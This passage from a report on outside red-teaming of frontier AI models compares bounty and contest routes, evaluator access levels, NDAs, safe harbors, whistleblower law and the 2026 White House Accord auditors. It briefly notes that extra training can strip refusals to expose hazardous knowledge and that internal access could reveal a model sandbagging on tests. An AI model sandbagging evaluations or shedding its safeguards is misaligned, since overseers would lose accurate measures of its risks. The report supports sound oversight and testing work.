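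Both opinions suit his business, because developers have more reason to hire Gray Swan if good testers are scarce, and Gray Swan needs beginners to keep joining. The first opinion is still believable, because the public bounties have also moved towards agents and OpenAI's staff expected testing to demand more knowledge as models improved. His optimism about beginners has less support, since the Melbourne lawyer made his name when models were much easier to fool.

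### The routes compared

The table gives the latest terms for each route, with a date where they may have changed since.

| Route | Who may enter | What they test | Pay | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Closed to new applicants since December 2023 | Unreleased and released models | Paid by project, no public rate | Their own research, but project work falls under an NDA |
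| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Applicants whom OpenAI vets | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Testers sign an NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Released products, mainly agents | Up to $7,500 | Not in the announcement |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Experienced red teamers, by invitation | Claude Opus 4 and other safety systems (May 2025) | Up to $25,000 in the previous round | Not in the announcement |
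| Anthropic Fable 5 programme | Security researchers | The released model, for cybersecurity jailbreaks | No amount announced | Not in the announcement |
| Anthropic public bug bounty | The public, except people under US sanctions | Infrastructure and code | Cash, with $100 for some minor reports | Findings, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Google AI bounty | Security researchers | Released AI products | Up to $30,000 (October 2025) | Not in the launch coverage |
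| Gray Swan public Arena | The public | Models with safeguards | Prizes, $300,000 in the October 2026 contest | Not in the launch coverage |
| Gray Swan private arenas | Vetted testers | Models, sometimes without safeguards | No public rate | Testers sign an NDA |

People with no track record can enter the public bounties and the public Arena, where they work on products or models with safeguards in place. They generally need an invitation to see an unreleased system or a model without safeguards. Of these routes, only the Arena has a training path for beginners that might lead to an invitation.

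### Whether it leads to a job

There are only a few anecdotes about people moving from this kind of work into AI safety jobs. The Melbourne lawyer is evidence that an amateur can beat professionals at a contest, but not that employers hire the winners. Labenz became a well-known commentator on AI after testing GPT-4, but he could afford two months of unpaid work and already had friends in AI safety.

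The organisers offer their best testers chances to do more testing. Anthropic moved people from one bounty to the next, and Gray Swan invites its top performers to work for clients. These opportunities could help someone build a reputation, but they aren't salaried jobs. Gray Swan also issues certificates, which are too new for anyone to know whether employers value them.

A more modest reason to take part is that a few weekends can show people whether they like the work. *Bug Bounty Program* presents OpenAI's bounty partly as a way of "testing your fit for a certain career path". The listing appears on an opportunities board run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Someone who fails to find a universal jailbreak in a leading model has learned almost nothing about their own talent, because 183 people whom Anthropic had admitted to its bounty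 failed too. A beginner would learn more from challenges that some people can solve.

A better study of whether contests help people get safety jobs would follow everyone who entered, including those who won nothing, and compare them with similar people who spent the time on a course or research project. Without that comparison, even a long list of winners with safety jobs would prove little, because people who can break a frontier model might well have found such jobs anyway.

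## Limited access, confidentiality and the protection of testers

The company running a red-teaming programme decides how much of the model outside testers see, what they may say about it and when they have to leave. All three have critics, and the companies have good answers to some of the criticism. The debate rests on argument and individual cases, and none of the main papers measures how often an NDA stopped a tester from disclosing an important finding, or how often a company dropped a tester for complaining.

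### How much outsiders can see

The most detailed account of access comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They argue that organisations testing whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon often get too little access to the model, too little information about it and too little time.

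Most outside testers have "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. They can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and they can't repeat each one often enough to catch rare failures. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 times. A tester who makes the request 100 times has about a 99% chance of seeing only refusals, but a product with millions of users could give the dangerous answer regularly.

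With "grey-box" access, testers can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text, which lets them estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to turn up. They may also be able to train the model further on their own examples. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them, and a little extra training can remove the refusals and reveal it. "White-box" access also lets testers examine the model's internal workings, which might show that it is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Researchers have used such methods on openly available models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried them on a closed one.

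Testers who know little about a model can also misread its answers. If it fails a question about pathogens, it may not know the answer, or the developer's standing instructions may forbid it to reply. Testers could use a list of the hazardous subjects in the training data to decide where to look, and the company's own results to check whether they had missed something. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance was useful, but access to the results would have been more useful.

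In one to three weeks, testers can usually find only the obvious faults. They have to rely on existing tests and have little time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, about 15 working days.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to standards named in the Code.

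| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, including from versions without safety training or filters | The developer's standing instructions, hazardous subjects in the training data, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| 2 | Also output probabilities and further training | Also detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | "The state of the art" |
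| 3 | Also full access to internal workings and filters | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The paper presents this as its own reading of the Code and acknowledges that others may read it differently. By its standard, a one-week test falls short of even the lowest level. Labenz's two months with GPT-4-early gave him roughly the time and model access that level 1 requires, but not the information.

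Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. A malicious tester could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Output probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design, and a list of weaknesses in the filters would help anyone trying to get past them. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a longer test can delay a release.

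Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with precautions that other industries already use. Testers could work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Their accounts could be temporary and shut off automatically, and a log could record what they open. They might read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. One staff member could handle communication with them, and companies could use standard terms instead of negotiating each test from scratch. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies that take these precautions.

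That seems right for an established organisation with its own security staff, although the evidence offered comes from other industries and includes no figures on leaks by AI testers. It is less convincing for individuals, because a company can check a freelance tester's background but has less to go on than with an institute it works with every few months. Deeper access could therefore make tests much better without improving a newcomer's chances of becoming a tester.

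### What testers may tell the public

Labenz objects to developers' habit of keeping outside testers' findings under NDA. He argues that the public has a right to know, above all, what frontier systems can currently do. His practical argument is that a system with so many possible uses "can only be understood collectively, over time". During the GPT-4 test, outsiders who might have spotted something the red team missed had only rumours to work with.

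The best argument for secrecy is that some findings are dangerous in themselves. A transcript that proves a model can help someone make a biological weapon may also give readers that help. A working jailbreak is useful to criminals until the company fixes it, and perhaps afterwards against other companies' models. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is reasonable but benefits the public less. Another reason for secrecy is the fear that news of a powerful model makes competitors hurry. Labenz thinks this fear is why another tester reported him.

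OpenAI also points out that it publishes many of its testers' findings in system cards. GPT-4's card did contain a good deal of information about the model, including answers that embarrassed the company. But the company chooses what goes into a system card, and usually publishes it only when the model comes out, too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, and that readers often can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result.

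Much of this dispute goes away if companies disclose what a model can do but not how to make it do it. The public can learn that GPT-4-early helped a chemist find a possible chemical weapon without learning which compound it was. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits: the full report goes to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. This would have suited Labenz's case, since the board member he spoke to had never used GPT-4. Withholding details wouldn't settle the worry about racing, because news of a new ability could be enough to make competitors speed up.

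Testers who have not signed an NDA may also keep quiet. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe researchers who were unsure what they could safely publish and shared their findings only with close contacts. They drew on informal conversations among themselves and colleagues, and acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who avoided the work because of the uncertainty.

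### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model without an invitation, but the company can close their account. In 2024 the leading developers' terms of service prohibited most red teaming, including jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues knew of good-faith researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company. Midjourney did this most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its system reproduced copyrighted images, without giving a warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars if the company doesn't give refunds.

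"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company agrees not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law, which forbids breaking certain digital locks. A tester would have to report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith.

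The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects the tester's account from suspension. It is hard to tell a researcher from a criminal, since both may send the same prompts. One solution is for universities or non-profits to vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. The other solution is an appeals process for people whose accounts the company has suspended.

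The protection depends on what people did, and anyone who broke the reporting rules or the law would lose it. This is the reply to companies that might worry about criminals posing as researchers. The legal promise covers only lawsuits by the company. It can't protect someone from prosecution for producing images that are illegal to make, for example, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide protection too.

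By March 2024, companies had adopted only part of this proposal. Several had safe harbors for conventional security research, but Anthropic and Meta kept the final say on who was acting in good faith. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the scope of this protection was unclear. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbors for safety research and auditing in January 2026, so they had probably not become standard.

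For outsiders, safe harbors are the most useful reform discussed here, because they would let people build a public record without an invitation. But under the vetting scheme, a university that must answer for misuse will probably prefer its own staff and students, so people without an institution would again have to look for a sponsor.

### Testers the company chooses, pays and can remove

A safe harbor for released products wouldn't have helped Labenz, whom OpenAI removed from the test of an unreleased model. Invited testers depend on the company for access, and usually for pay and future invitations. Longpre and colleagues also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps people get into its access programmes.

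Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include the GPT-4 tester José Hernández-Orallo, suggest ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. These rules suit firms, but a compulsory waiting period could be a serious obstacle for a freelance red teamer hoping to be hired by a developer.

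Labenz wants the government to establish that companies can't cut off red teams for reporting concerns. Defining a report is difficult because any workable rule would have to let a company remove testers who leak. A rule that protected only reports to the board wouldn't have covered Labenz's talks with the friends who helped him reach the board. Testers would therefore need a named contact outside the team running the test.

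Few companies seem to have many candidates for that job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. A company may have such people without mentioning them in its policy, but then the policy doesn't help a tester find them.

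Labenz's boldest proposal would require anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to allow continuous public red-teaming during training. The developer could keep its training methods secret. Public testing would remove the company's power to choose testers and let outsiders raise the alarm months before release. But a model in training may have few safeguards, and the public includes people who would misuse it. Labenz also opposes unrestricted access to the most powerful systems, and he doesn't explain how to reconcile the two positions. Giving the public filtered access and vetted testers unfiltered access would be safer, though it would again raise the question of who does the vetting.

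Aviv Ovadya, who also tested GPT-4, thinks red-teaming protects too little. He told McCarty Carino in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that it mostly protects the system itself, although a model like GPT-4 can also damage public institutions and people's trust in them. His alternative is "violet teaming". By his definition, quoted in a National Academies presentation, testers work out how a system might harm an institution or a public good, then help build tools that use the same system to defend that institution or good. For instance, if a model could flood people with fraudulent messages, a violet team might use it to build a fraud detector before the model's release.

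This would give people who understand elections, courts or schools more to contribute than a list of bad answers. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, raises the related questions of whose interests testing protects and who decides what counts as a fault. For the second question, Ovadya proposes a citizens' assembly, which pays a random sample of the public to study an issue and recommend where to draw the line. Meta ran small pilots on climate misinformation in five countries. Ovadya also had backing to try the idea at Twitter, but the company laid off nearly everyone he was working with. Violet teaming also depends on company support, since testers still need the developer to give them early access.

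### Whether whistleblower law covers testers

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such law did little for the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed an open letter in 2024, because the risks that worried them weren't illegal yet. The newer laws and bills try to fix this, but they were written with employees in mind.

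California's law, in force since January 2026, does the least for outside testers. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of the state's frontier AI law, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law therefore doesn't protect freelance or unpaid testers. It is less clear whether it protects people who test models as employees of an outside firm, because the definition doesn't say whose employees they must be.

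The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The prejudice and invented facts that several GPT-4 testers found would fall far short of that threshold. Labenz might have struggled to meet it too, even as an employee, because his worry was about GPT-4's successor.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further by covering current and former independent contractors and protecting reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Paid testers could report to a regulator, to Congress, or to someone at the company with the authority to act, and no contract, including an NDA, could take that right away. An NDA might still stop them from going to the press.

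But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. Most of the GPT-4 testers whom the Financial Times interviewed would be covered, but Labenz, who took no money, and contestants who won nothing apparently would not. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed widening the definition of who can report. Congress had not passed the bill as of August 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

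The EU has the broadest protection. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, self-employed people, volunteers and unpaid trainees who learned of a breach through their work. The AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. An unpaid tester would have a reasonable claim to count as a volunteer. But the directive only protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it is weaker than the American bill for someone who thinks a model is dangerous but legal.

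Even a tester covered by the law would find retaliation hard to prove. OpenAI planned to bring new people into its projects, so a tester who never heard from the company again couldn't easily show that a complaint was the reason. The money at stake would often be small too, even though the Senate bill offers twice the lost pay, plus damages and legal costs.

### The White House Accord's auditors

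In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the same date. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

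For individuals, the most likely benefit is a job at an auditing firm. These firms will need people who can test models, and Brundage and colleagues already thought the supply of auditors had to grow fast. Staff would have access that freelancers rarely get, although the firms may well prefer people with experience in security or accounting to winners of jailbreak contests.

The Accord won't make it easier to join a red team, and none of the published deadlines covers NDAs or the removal of testers. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which is one of the main complaints about red-teaming. The new board committees could give testers somewhere to raise concerns, if the companies tell them whom to contact.
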